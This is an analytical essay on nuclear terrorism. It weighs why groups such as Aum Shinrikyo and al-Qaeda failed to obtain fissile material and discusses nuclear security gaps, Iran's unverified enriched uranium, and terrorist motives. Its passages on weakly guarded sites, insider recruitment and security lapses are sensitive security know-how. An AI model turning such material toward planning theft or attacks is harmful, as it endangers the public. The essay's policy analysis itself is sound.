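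In 1977 terrorists attacked an American base in Germany that held nuclear weapons, and one published account argues that they meant to steal some. The base commander disagreed, arguing that thieves would have brought a larger and more capable force. In 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead storage sites but did not attack them. In another incident, an armed group overpowered the guards at a nuclear facility and took complete control of it, but the facility was still under construction and the group seems to have had no interest in theft.

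Bunn suggests several reasons why terrorists did not attack the weakly guarded sites. They may not have known which sites held weapons-usable material or how lightly guarded they were. They may have thought, perhaps correctly, that an open assault would set off a hunt so intense that they would not have time to turn the material into a bomb. Or they may not have been ready to build one, and so saw no point in a raid that would reveal their intentions.

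Of these suggestions, only poor information supports denial as an explanation, and even then ignorance protected the material more than guards did. Fear of being hunted after a theft counts as disruption, or the expectation of it. A group that stayed away because it could not yet build a bomb is an example of difficulty. A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone wanted the material enough. Bunn thinks there may have been no group with both the interest and the ability before the late 1980s, and only one or two at a time afterwards. If so, a watchman and a fence were enough for most of the atomic age because no terrorists tried to steal the material.

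The lack of attacks on poorly guarded sites is therefore evidence that denying terrorists access to material is not the whole explanation. If guards had been the main obstacle, some group should at least have tried to attack the sites with the fewest guards. The reputation of nuclear security may have discouraged some groups, but a group that believed every site was well guarded could have learned otherwise by looking at a poorly protected reactor from the road.

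An armed raid is only one way to get material, though, and both groups known to have made a serious effort preferred to buy it. The puzzle also applies mainly to the past, because many reactors have since closed or given up HEU. A group looking today would find fewer easy targets, so denial is a more plausible explanation for recent years than for the 1980s.

The break-in at Pelindaba, a research centre near Pretoria that stored HEU from South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons, shows how hard it is to classify an actual intrusion. Two armed groups attacked the site one night in November 2007. One group got inside, reached the emergency control centre, shot and wounded an employee, and escaped after about 45 minutes. The other fled after guards opened fire. South African officials treated the break-in as a burglary, while some foreign analysts suspected that the intruders were after the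 uranium and had inside help. Nobody has shown that the intruders tried to reach the HEU, and their identities have never become public.

The break-in is good evidence that armed outsiders could enter a site with bomb material and leave again. Their aim is unknown. Two armed teams would be unusual for a burglary at a nuclear site, but nobody went for the uranium, as thieves seeking it would have done. Neither side of the debate can therefore use the break-in to show that security defeated a terrorist attempt or that terrorists never made one.

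### The 2026 Nuclear Security Index

Security has recently been getting worse in the countries that hold most of the material. NTI lowered its scores for both Russia and the United States in its September 2026 index, and the American drop was the largest for any country between two editions. Russia lost points mainly because it suspended international cooperation and is producing more weapons-usable material. The United States has also suspended cooperation, but its score fell mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, is becoming less independent.

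These are causes for concern, but they are only indirect evidence of how well the material is guarded. Most American HEU and plutonium belongs to the Energy and Defense Departments, and the commission does not regulate their weapons sites, so a less independent commission is little evidence about the security of most of the stock. American specialists once visited Russian sites and helped pay for upgrades there. Now that this cooperation has ended, part of the problem is that foreign governments have less chance to see whether the improvements have lasted.

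Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees at those facilities to report suspicious activity, according to NTI's companion article. This is surprising, because many known thefts involved insiders, and colleagues are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Only 12 of the 50 require annual cybersecurity assessments, which NTI considers the bare minimum now that AI-powered cyberattacks are advancing so fast. Computers track the material and run the cameras, alarms and door controls, so an intruder in the network could help a thief in the building. Thirty-three of the 50 hold joint exercises between a site's own guards and outside forces, but only 21 hold them every year.

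The index scores rules and conditions, but does not measure how many thefts they have prevented. A plant may expect its staff to report odd behaviour even if no national law requires it, and a country with an excellent law may not enforce it. The 50 also include countries that have nuclear power plants but no bomb material, where the main danger is sabotage. Thefts of weapons-usable material are far too rare to test whether countries with low scores suffer more of them. The lower scores are therefore a reason to expect more risk, but the size of the increase is unknown.

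International cooperation has shrunk at the same time. Russia and the United States founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006, and it had grown to 89 member countries when it paused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Of the countries in the index, 63 have joined its successor, but Russia, China and India have not.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

The most serious current failure of nuclear accounting is in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. That enrichment level is well above the 20 percent threshold for HEU, though below the roughly 90 percent that states prefer for weapons. Britain, France and Germany, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), put Iran's HEU at more than ten "significant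 quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

The stock weighs about sixty times as much as all the stolen HEU in Mueller's total. Before the bombing, inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency had estimated the remaining 8 kilograms. Nothing suggests that those 8 kilograms were missing, but they weighed slightly more than all the HEU known to have been stolen.

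The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation in July, signed an agreement on new inspection procedures in September and declared it void in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By June 2026 the agency had managed to inspect only the Bushehr power plant, and it reported that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium.

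Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was still unverified in late autumn. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were therefore demanding that Iran let inspectors back in. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's November report, seen by Reuters, in which the agency says it does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material.

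This does not show that anyone has stolen the uranium, and Iran may know exactly where all of it is. IAEA inspectors count material to detect whether a government has diverted it to weapons, but they do not guard it. The uranium is also in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, so a thief would have to process it further before it could go into a weapon. But if a few kilograms disappeared, the agency would have no recent count with which to detect the loss. If some turned up for sale five years from now, the agency's records could not show when it had left Iran's control.

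Iran may have made its uranium stockpile harder to steal. American intelligence sources told CNN that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the access points, according to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). A terrorist group would find it very hard to dig the uranium out from behind rubble and mines. The rubble and mines would also keep inspectors from counting the uranium, and the sources thought this might also help Iran claim that it cannot reach the material either.

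## Case histories of the groups that tried

Few terrorist groups have sought the fissile material that states guard. The best documented are the cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both had money, somewhere safe to work and leaders who talked about nuclear weapons. Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, add militants from Russia's North Caucasus. Islamic State later held a city that contained powerful radioactive sources. The histories of these groups are mostly about the search for fissile material.

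### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, Aum's founder, preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would bring on Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. He turned to violence after the cult did badly in Japan's 1990 general election. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a set of case studies for the US Air Force, describes a group unusually well placed to act on his beliefs. Aum had attracted more than 300 scientists, many with promises of research money and good laboratories. Japan's legal protections for religious organisations largely shielded it from state interference, and at its height it may have had 35,000 followers in Russia.

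Aum first tried to buy a weapon. Asahara led a delegation to Moscow in 1992 and met some of the country's most senior politicians. Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, befriended him and reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of Asahara's lieutenants, made eight trips to Russia in 1994. His notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million. A US senator involved in hearings on the cult said it was unclear whether the notes reflected real negotiations.

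Nobody sold Aum a warhead, and Russia's nuclear energy minister declined even to meet its representatives. RAND suggests that officials may have suspected the cult of working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of passing nuclear technology to a foreign sect. Aum's contacts, though good, may also not have been good enough to secure a sale.

This counts as denial, although guards and fences had little to do with it. Russian nuclear security was very poor in those years. The Kurchatov Institute, a research centre in Moscow, reportedly held hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium and employed some of Aum's followers. American congressional investigators concluded that the cult had recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. Aum may therefore have had the kind of insiders responsible for most known thefts, but there is no public evidence that it asked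 them to steal anything. Perhaps it did ask and nobody found out, or perhaps Asahara preferred to ask influential men for a finished warhead so that he would not have to build one.

The cult also tried to mine its own uranium. In 1993 it bought a sheep farm at Banjawarn in Western Australia, obtained mineral licences through two front companies and brought in 25 people with mining equipment. They found little uranium, and Australia then refused to readmit some of the key members. The plan was hopeless anyway, because Aum had no realistic way to enrich any uranium it found.

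Aum's scientists had degrees in medicine, biochemistry, biology and genetic engineering, and RAND found nobody among them who was clearly a nuclear physicist. Their training suited chemical and biological weapons much better, and the cult put most of its effort into them. In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller cites an estimate by Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, that Aum spent $30 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Asahara had also set a deadline by predicting that Armageddon would begin in 1995. Aum had sarin ready in March of that year but was nowhere near having a bomb, so his followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

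Aum's history is good evidence that money is not enough. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* points out that the cult could not buy a major unconventional weapon on the black market even with a practically unlimited budget, and had to spend years developing chemical weapons with its own scientists. Its biological programme failed despite having people with relevant degrees. But Aum spent only about three years on the nuclear option, much of that time on a sheep farm, so it is a poor guide to what a patient group could do with the same money.

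Aum failed because of a combination of denial, since the Russians would not sell, and difficulty, since a chemical weapon was much easier to make. Disruption explains almost none of the failure. The Australian entry ban ended a plan that had no prospects anyway, and the Japanese and Russian authorities moved against the cult only after the subway attack, when it had already prioritized sarin.

Some members may have stayed interested in nuclear matters after the arrests. In 2000 Japanese police found that software companies linked to the cult had collected data on nuclear facilities in several countries, the routes of nuclear fuel shipments in Japan and the backgrounds of 75 researchers. A spokesman said the cult wanted to know how to respond to reactor accidents. The information would also have been useful to a thief or a saboteur, but nobody has shown that the cult meant to use it that way.

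### Al-Qaeda's uranium deal in Sudan

The history of al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts begins in 1993, when Osama bin Laden was living in Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, who defected from al-Qaeda in 1996, testified at a New York trial in 2001 that the group had sent him to meet a man outside Khartoum who was selling uranium, supposedly from South Africa. Al-Qaeda was willing to pay $1.5 million, but the purchase may never have happened.

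Writers disagree about what happened next. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, an article in The Washington Quarterly, reports as fact that al-Qaeda paid the money and that a test in Cyprus found the uranium genuine. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's search for al-Qaeda's unconventional weapons after 2001, includes the same story in his chronology, *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, but attributes it to al-Fadl, who never saw inside the container and only heard later that the contents were genuine. RAND summarizes the testimony as saying that al-Fadl did not know whether the deal ever took place.

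Two other versions are even less favourable. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks for the American government, thought that swindlers had cheated bin Laden's aides. In *The Looming Tower*, which Mueller cites, the journalist Lawrence Wright reports that both the man who supposedly bought the uranium and a Sudanese intelligence agent say the deal never happened, although there were other scams at the time.

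Al-Fadl is a weak witness. He defected after al-Qaeda caught him stealing $110,000, and he tried to sell his story around the Middle East before the Americans bought it. Wright's two sources also have reasons to lie, since one would be admitting that he bought nuclear material for bin Laden and the other that Sudanese intelligence knew about it. The testimony supports the claim that al-Qaeda wanted uranium and was ready to pay for it, but Harmouch reports the purchase with more confidence than the testimony justifies.

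Even if her version is right, al-Qaeda may not have had bomb material, because the uranium could have been genuine without being highly enriched. If bin Laden did obtain highly enriched uranium in 1994, it is odd that his people kept trying to buy more and that nobody has found any trace of it since.

In another deal that went wrong, Mamdouh Salim, who handled bin Laden's search for nuclear material, apparently fell for an offer of low-grade reactor fuel. According to press accounts, al-Qaeda also paid for "red mercury". Swindlers in the 1990s used that name for supposed weapons material that was usually either fictitious or radioactive waste. The buyers were not physicists and could not tell it from real weapons material.

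The groups could not judge an offer by its price either. In 1998 an Italian gang with links to organised crime agreed to sell undercover police a fuel rod that had vanished from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the 1970s. The price was about $12.6 million, more than eight times what al-Qaeda reportedly offered in Sudan and not far below the figure in Hayakawa's notebook for a complete warhead. The rod contained a few hundred grams of uranium enriched to about 20 percent, a tiny fraction of what a weapon would need.

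### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan

Bin Laden moved to Afghanistan in 1996, and the Taliban gave him sanctuary there for the next five years. His deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon, took charge of the work on unconventional weapons. Bunn (2021) writes in *Twenty Years After 9/11, Terrorists Could Still Go Nuclear* that the nuclear programme reported directly to Zawahiri and got as far as "crude but sensible" tests with conventional explosives in the desert. According to Mowatt-Larssen's chronology, the tests were run by Abdel Aziz al-Masri, a chemical engineer and explosives expert who had reportedly taught himself about nuclear matters.

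These tests are the best evidence that al-Qaeda had begun practical work. Somebody had thought about the problem sensibly enough to impress Bunn. But terrorist groups already know explosives better than any other part of the job, and al-Qaeda could run such tests without any prospect of getting uranium or plutonium.

In August 2001, weeks before the September 11 attacks, bin Laden and Zawahiri met two Pakistani nuclear scientists, Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. Mahmood had headed a reactor that produces plutonium, and Pakistani authorities had pushed him into retirement because of his extremist sympathies. He later told interrogators that he had drawn a very rough sketch of a bomb and advised bin Laden that producing the material would be too hard. Bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had the material. RAND reports that bin Laden told Mahmood about some radioactive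 material from an Islamist group in Uzbekistan, and Mahmood said it was unsuitable for a nuclear weapon.

Mueller describes these discussions as "academic" and stresses that the scientists did not know how to build a bomb. He is probably right about their knowledge, and RAND also thinks it unlikely that Mahmood had the necessary expertise. But bin Laden would not have raised the subject if he had no interest in it. The exchange also suggests that, some eight years after the supposed purchase in Sudan, he still lacked usable material and had no one on his own staff who could tell him so.

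Bin Laden may have hoped that Mahmood would bring in better-qualified colleagues. Al-Qaeda also reportedly approached associates of A.Q. Khan, but they turned it down, even though Khan's network was then supplying Libya. Aum was likewise refused in Moscow by people who did business with other dubious customers.

After the American invasion that October, allied forces and journalists found many of the papers al-Qaeda had left behind. CNN obtained a document titled "Superbomb" in Kabul and passed it to David Albright, a physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security. He judged that its bomb designs were not credible and that al-Qaeda had not progressed beyond theory. Other documents showed more knowledge but contained elementary mistakes, including references to something called "Saturium". Experts from the CIA and the US Energy Department found no sign that the group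 had obtained fissile material. A weapon designer who reviewed the evidence for RAND thought that al-Qaeda also lacked technologies that even a gun-type device requires.

Al-Qaeda probably destroyed or removed some of its papers before it fled, so those that remained may understate its progress. But a working nuclear programme also needs workshops, equipment and staff, which are harder to remove quickly, and the searches found little sign of them. Al-Qaeda left much more behind from its biological programme, including a laboratory in Kandahar for work on anthrax.

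### A serious programme or a passing interest

Mowatt-Larssen reads this record as a patient, decade-long effort to steal or build a nuclear device. In his view, nuclear and large-scale biological weapons were al-Qaeda's top priority in this field. The most senior leaders managed the work and kept it secret from the rest of the organisation, as they did with the preparations for the attacks of 11 September. Harmouch says al-Qaeda's efforts were far more advanced than people remember, and thinks the group might have acquired or built a working nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its Afghan sanctuary and secured Pakistan's help.

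Stenersen reached almost the opposite conclusion after a long study of the available material. As Mueller reports it, she found little evidence that ideas about nuclear and other unconventional weapons became plans, or that al-Qaeda gave such weapons priority over ordinary attacks. Mueller adds that some members of bin Laden's circle were keen on them, but that bin Laden had little interest and would not pay for them.

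Stenersen cites files on a computer that al-Qaeda left behind, which show that the group earmarked only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on unconventional weapons, apparently all of it for crude chemical work and perhaps some biological work. Aum reportedly spent at least 7,500 times as much on sarin.

The comparison makes the sceptics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. Aum's $30 million paid for a manufacturing programme, whereas the al-Qaeda figure is a research budget found on one computer. If Mowatt-Larssen is right about the secrecy, the nuclear budget would have been kept elsewhere. And if al-Fadl told the truth, al-Qaeda was once ready to spend $1.5 million on a single purchase. Still, secrecy is a convenient explanation for missing evidence, because the evidence would also be missing if there had been no nuclear budget. Those who believe the programme was serious have not produced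 a larger figure for what al-Qaeda spent on nuclear research in Afghanistan.

Prisoners' statements have not settled how far al-Qaeda's nuclear effort went. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, reportedly said that it never went beyond searching the internet, which supports Mueller's argument. But according to Mowatt-Larssen's chronology, Mohammed at first confirmed information about a nuclear programme and later took some of it back. CIA interrogators had tortured him before he made the later statements, and he told a military tribunal that he had given false information, so neither side should rely on what he said.

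The two readings conflict less than their wording suggests. A project can report to the second most powerful man in an organisation and still consist of a few people with very little money. That fits the desert tests, the amateurish papers and the meeting with Mahmood better than either a methodical programme or a complete lack of interest does. It would also explain why people who had dealt with different parts of al-Qaeda gave such different accounts of the project.

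The attacks of 11 September are some evidence that getting a nuclear bomb was not al-Qaeda's top priority. If it had been, the leadership would have had good reason to protect its sanctuary in Afghanistan until it had one. Instead, bin Laden did the thing most likely to bring an American army there. Mowatt-Larssen thinks al-Qaeda expected to use weapons of mass destruction in the larger war that would follow. If so, it started the war without them. Bin Laden was evidently not willing to wait, though he may have misjudged the American response.

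### Militants in the North Caucasus and Islamic State

From 1994, Chechen separatists and their allies fought two wars against Russia on its own territory, which held the world's largest stock of fissile material. Bunn and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists including several retired Russian officers, conclude that North Caucasus groups both said they were seeking nuclear weapons and tried to acquire them.

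The best-known incidents involved radioactive material that could not have fuelled a nuclear explosion. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev correctly told a television station that there was a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. He got publicity from a dirty-bomb ingredient without dispersing it or attaching explosives to it, which suggests that at least some of these groups valued the threat more than the weapon. In 1999 fighters from another faction tried to steal nuclear waste from a plant in Grozny.

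In 2001, teams scouted Russian warhead stores. This would be much more serious evidence if the teams came from the North Caucasus, because groups there lived near the material, spoke Russian and had contacts among smugglers, unlike al-Qaeda's buyers in Khartoum. But the teams' identity and purpose are not publicly established, and the Russian government had an interest in presenting its Chechen enemies as nuclear terrorists.

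Islamic State was richer than any of the other groups and controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria. In 2015 its English-language magazine published a hypothetical account of the group buying a nuclear device through corrupt officials in Pakistan. Later that year, Belgian police investigating the Paris attacks found secretly filmed footage of the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre. They could not establish what the people who filmed it wanted from him. The footage is more worrying than the magazine article because kidnapping or blackmailing an employee is a plausible way to get an insider's help.

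Islamic State held Mosul from 2014 to 2017 but did not use the cobalt-60 stored there, an intensely radioactive metal that would have worked in a dirty bomb. The Washington Post later reported that the cobalt was inside two radiotherapy machines, which had been in storage throughout that time. Iraqi officials found the machines intact when they regained the area.

Lack of access and the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon can't explain why Islamic State left the cobalt alone, because nobody guarded it against the group and a dirty bomb needs no nuclear design work. Its fighters may not have known what the machines containing it were, or may have been afraid of the radiation. Moral objections are unlikely to have held the group back, since it used chlorine and mustard gas. The case shows that a violent group may not use every dangerous material within its reach. It is much weaker evidence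 about HEU, which is far more useful for mass killing and far less dangerous to handle than cobalt-60.

### How much disruption explains

Albright took al-Qaeda's nuclear interest more seriously than Mueller does, but still concluded that the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan "nipped in the bud" whatever the group had begun. He thought the chance of al-Qaeda setting off a nuclear explosive was low afterwards. Mowatt-Larssen calls disruption "one likely explanation" for the absence of an attack with weapons of mass destruction. He also suggests that al-Qaeda's planners could not get a weapon spectacular enough to follow 11 September and would not settle for less.

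Harmouch quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who mainly credits the US government, particularly the CIA and the National Security Agency, with preventing any al-Qaeda attack on American soil after 2001. Morell thinks it "even possible" that intelligence work kept al-Qaeda from acquiring a Pakistani nuclear weapon.

Morell knew things that outside scholars do not, but he was also praising the agency he used to run, and the evidence needed to check the Pakistani claim is not public. Good public records document the arrests and killings that made it harder for al-Qaeda to attack the United States by any means, but Morell himself called it only a possibility that the same work stopped a particular nuclear acquisition.

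An episode from 2003 shows how hard such claims are to judge. According to Mowatt-Larssen's chronology, al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia was in contact with senior members in Iran that spring about buying three supposed Russian nuclear devices, and a Pakistani specialist was to inspect them. American officials took the report seriously enough to warn Russia, Saudi Arabia and even Iran. In May, the Saudis arrested many of the people involved. In June, the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years.

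No such attack came. The arrests may have stopped al-Qaeda from buying real devices, but it is at least as likely that the devices were fake, given how often swindlers had fooled the group before. Its wish to have an expert inspect them suggests that it had learned something from its earlier mistakes and was still interested in nuclear weapons after losing Afghanistan.

Disruption was probably not the main reason why al-Qaeda has no bomb. By the time of the invasion, the group had spent about eight years in two sanctuaries without getting past the first step of its nuclear project. Its anthrax project, by contrast, seems to have been advancing. Pakistani and Malaysian scientists had set up a laboratory and were working on the bacteria when the invasion scattered them. RAND lists several possible reasons for the nuclear failure, including better security than Western analysts assumed, a shortage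 of the right experts and a black market full of police and frauds. A British defence official told RAND's researchers that al-Qaeda had too many projects running at once.

Disruption therefore explains little of al-Qaeda's failure before 2001. The invasion did take away its chance to learn, recruit and try again under a friendly government's protection. How much that mattered depends on whether another eight years in Afghanistan would have gone better than the first eight, and Albright and Mueller would presumably disagree about that.

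### Intentions and safe havens in 2025 and 2026

By 2021 both al-Qaeda and Islamic State had suffered what Bunn calls "tremendous blows". Many of their leaders were dead, Islamic State had lost its territory, and many terrorist attacks were no more sophisticated than driving a van into a crowd. Bunn considered the probability of a terrorist nuclear attack low, but high enough to justify more work to secure nuclear material.

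Harmouch argues that the danger has been growing again. She cites Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, who wrote in June 2025 that preparations were under way for an attack on the United States that would surpass 11 September. She also believes that al-Qaeda has regained safe havens, that American intelligence agencies see less of what happens in them, and that the spread of civilian technology with military uses is making unconventional weapons easier to develop.

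The statement is evidence of hostility and ambition, but weak evidence of a nuclear programme. Al-Qosi was repeating propaganda from 2023, and an attack could surpass 11 September without nuclear weapons. Mowatt-Larssen, who takes the threat seriously, concedes that much of al-Qaeda's talk about such weapons may be meant to frighten its enemies and rally its followers. Harmouch's other sources may be stronger, but she runs a consultancy that works for the government on counterterrorism, so she has a professional interest in officials paying attention to the threat.

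Her point about safe havens is more persuasive. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, and the following year an American drone killed Zawahiri at a house in central Kabul. His presence there showed that al-Qaeda's leaders could again live under Taliban protection, though his death showed that the protection was limited. A nuclear workshop would be larger and harder to hide than one man, but the Americans had been hunting Zawahiri for more than twenty years and had a strong reason to keep looking.

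If Harmouch is right that intelligence coverage has declined, the lack of public reports about terrorist nuclear programmes in 2026 is less reassuring than it would have been in 2010. Reduced coverage also makes her claims about what al-Qaeda is doing harder to verify. The last time al-Qaeda had a sanctuary, it failed to find anyone who had fissile material and would part with it, and another sanctuary would not solve that problem.

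### What a few secret programmes can show

RAND's researchers warned that the historical record was small, full of gaps and poorly understood, and it has grown little in the twenty years since. Most of what the public knows about al-Qaeda's programme comes from a defector, prisoners, abandoned papers and the recollections of intelligence officers. Each of these sources has an obvious weakness, and books and articles that seem to confirm one another often rely on the same testimony, as the different accounts of the Sudan deal do.

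There have probably been more attempts than the known ones. Investigators learned most of what they know about Aum's dealings in Russia because the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway, and they searched al-Qaeda's Afghan houses because of 11 September. A group that inquired about uranium, got nowhere and never did anything as conspicuous as those attacks might have escaped notice. This weakens the argument that few groups have tried, since it relies on the number of known attempts. There may also have been more failures than anyone has counted.

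Two well-documented failures are enough to show that money and a sanctuary don't guarantee success, but not to establish how often a determined group would fail. If such attempts succeeded half the time, two in a row would still fail in one case out of four. The more useful evidence is that both groups stopped at the same point, without fissile material and with sellers who either refused or cheated them. This fits well with the explanation that they failed because they were denied the material, although refusals by officials and smugglers contributed at least as much to that as guards did.

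The evidence on Aum is better in one respect, because researchers interviewed its members at length. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a study based on interviews with leading figures in the cult, some of them on death row, though these were mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Japan executed Asahara, Hayakawa and eleven others in 2018, so researchers can no longer ask Hayakawa whether a Russian ever quoted him a price for a warhead.

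## Arguments about whether terrorists want nuclear weapons

Hundreds of terrorist groups have been active since 1945, but only a handful are known to have looked for fissile material. The simplest explanation is that the rest did not want a nuclear weapon. Guards and engineering problems don't obviously explain why they didn't try, because most never came near a nuclear site or a bomb design.

Expert opinion about terrorists' motives changed abruptly in 2001. Hansell and Potter write in the introduction to a book on combating nuclear terrorism that before then, people who worried about loose nuclear weapons mostly feared that hostile governments would get them. Few experts thought that terrorist groups aimed at large-scale nuclear violence. After 11 September it became conventional wisdom that some groups wanted nuclear explosives in order to inflict massive punishment. Mueller says in his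 Cato Institute chapter that alarmists simply moved their fears from large arsenals to small ones and then to tiny groups. The attacks did justify part of the change, since they showed that a group would deliberately kill thousands of civilians if it could, but they gave no evidence about whether any group preferred a nuclear weapon to other ways of killing.

### Why most groups would not want one

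Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists want many people watching rather than many people dead. They use violence to get attention and pressure a government, and beyond some point more deaths hurt their cause. The political scientist Ian Bellany writes that terrorists traditionally avoided extreme violence because they feared alienating the people they hoped to win over.

The strength of this restraint depends on a group's goals. Ferguson and Potter, whose book Moore's review essay discusses, distinguish among apocalyptic groups, politico-religious groups such as al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, separatists such as the IRA, and single-issue groups such as militant opponents of abortion. Separatists have the most to lose from a nuclear attack because they claim to speak for a population, usually live among it, and hope to govern it one day with other countries' recognition.

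A nuclear attack would also invite a response that few groups could survive. Global Security Review's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition* argues that terrorists can be deterred, contrary to the common view that they can't be because they have no territory to threaten. Most terrorists depend on local people for shelter and support, and those people could turn on them if they feared retaliation. The threat of retaliation would work better against a group with deep local roots than against a small cell living abroad.

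Most groups are also conservative about tactics. They already know how to use guns and ordinary explosives, which are cheap and reliable. A group can also make people fear a nuclear attack without having a nuclear weapon. Brendan Melley (2017), in *Nuclear Terrorism - Imminent Threat?*, remarks that al-Qaeda could in some respects already count as a nuclear power, because it had frightened Americans with the possibility of a nuclear attack without having to prove that it had a weapon.

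These arguments explain the behaviour of a typical group well, but they are mostly deductions from what such a group ought to want. There is hardly any public evidence of a group discussing a nuclear weapon and rejecting it because it would kill too many people. Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher who testified to the US Senate in 2008, warned against assuming that terrorists want mass casualties, but it would be equally unwise to assume that they all reject them.

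### The exceptions

Some groups do not need a sympathetic public. An apocalyptic cult may believe the world is about to end and that mass killing is part of the plan. A punitive group may see mass death as justice for past wrongs. Suleiman Abu Ghaith, then al-Qaeda's spokesman, wrote in 2002 that al-Qaeda had the right to kill four million Americans. Bellany names Aum Shinrikyo as the first group to abandon the old restraint on mass killing, and he thinks such groups are much harder to deter.

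The Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test* argues that a single nuclear weapon would let terrorists pursue their most ambitious aims, because one attack could change the course of history in a way that no number of truck bombs could. In a 2003 report, which Bunn cites in later work, he and two co-authors estimated that a 10-kiloton bomb at Grand Central Station in Manhattan on a working day could kill half a million people and do about $1 trillion of direct economic damage. With stakes this high, one group that wanted a bomb would be cause for concern even if every other group had the sense not to want one.

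That is a sound reason to guard fissile material. It is weaker as a prediction, because a group that wants to kill on this scale may settle for an easier weapon, as Aum did when it turned to sarin. Building a nuclear weapon also takes patience and technical skill. Groups that combine these with such extreme aims are much rarer than groups that only have the aims, though Aum, which had scientists, shows that they can exist.

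### What a group would do with a bomb

Most writers on nuclear terrorism assume that a group with a nuclear weapon would set it off. McIntosh and Storey (2018), in *Between acquisition and use*, call this the acquisition-use presumption and reject it. They argue that a group would have more attractive options than an immediate attack, that its internal politics would make detonation unlikely, and that an attack would increase the threats to the group's survival.

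In a later article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, McIntosh and Storey named four alternatives: blackmail, opacity, latency and dormancy. Blackmail means openly threatening to use the weapon unless a government gives way. Opacity means letting others suspect that the weapon exists without confirming it, as strategists say Israel does. A state is latent if it could assemble a weapon quickly but has not done so, and a group might do the same by keeping the components apart. Dormancy means keeping the weapon secret until the group decides to use it.

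A terrorist group could have reasons to keep a nuclear weapon rather than use it. If it detonates its only bomb, it loses the weapon and faces very powerful enemies. If it keeps the bomb, it might win concessions or deter an attack on its sanctuary. Its leaders may also disagree about what the weapon is for, and those who enjoy power or hope to govern have reasons to object to using it.

A reply in the same journal, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), rejects all three of McIntosh and Storey's arguments and concludes that the presumption remains a valid basis for thinking about the danger. A terrorist group probably couldn't keep a bomb for long. To blackmail a government, it would have to prove that the weapon was real, and any proof might help investigators find it. Without the army that a state has to protect its arsenal,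 the group would have to rely on secrecy, and the longer it hid the weapon, the more chances an informer would have to reveal it. A group that expected to lose the weapon would have a strong incentive to use it before that happened.

A group that kept a bomb would also have trouble controlling it. The Nautilus Institute's *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command Control and Communications* discusses the distance between decision-makers and those who carry out their decisions, and questions of loyalty, trust and competence between them. The leader of a hunted organisation would have to leave the weapon with subordinates he could rarely contact safely. They might use it without permission, sell it or surrender it.

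The groups most likely to show restraint with a nuclear weapon are probably also the least likely to try to get one. If only a group set on mass killing would accept the effort and danger, the cautious, calculating group that McIntosh and Storey describe may never have to decide what to do with a weapon.

McIntosh and Storey's argument is reassuring about what a nuclear-armed group would do, but it could also mean that more groups want nuclear weapons. Ferguson and Potter thought that the power to blackmail or deter opponents would appeal to virtually every type of group, including those with no wish to kill on a large scale. If a bomb is useful without being exploded, the fear of alienating supporters is a weaker reason not to want one. McIntosh and Storey's argument also cannot explain the absence of nuclear attacks so far, since no group is known to have had a weapon.

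### Why states are unlikely to hand one over

A terrorist group would not need to steal or build a nuclear weapon if a government gave it one. Bunn and others stress that a government would fear being discovered and losing control of the weapon. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear Terrorism* adds that nuclear weapons are very valuable to the states that have them. A government with a small arsenal would be giving away a noticeable part of its own protection.

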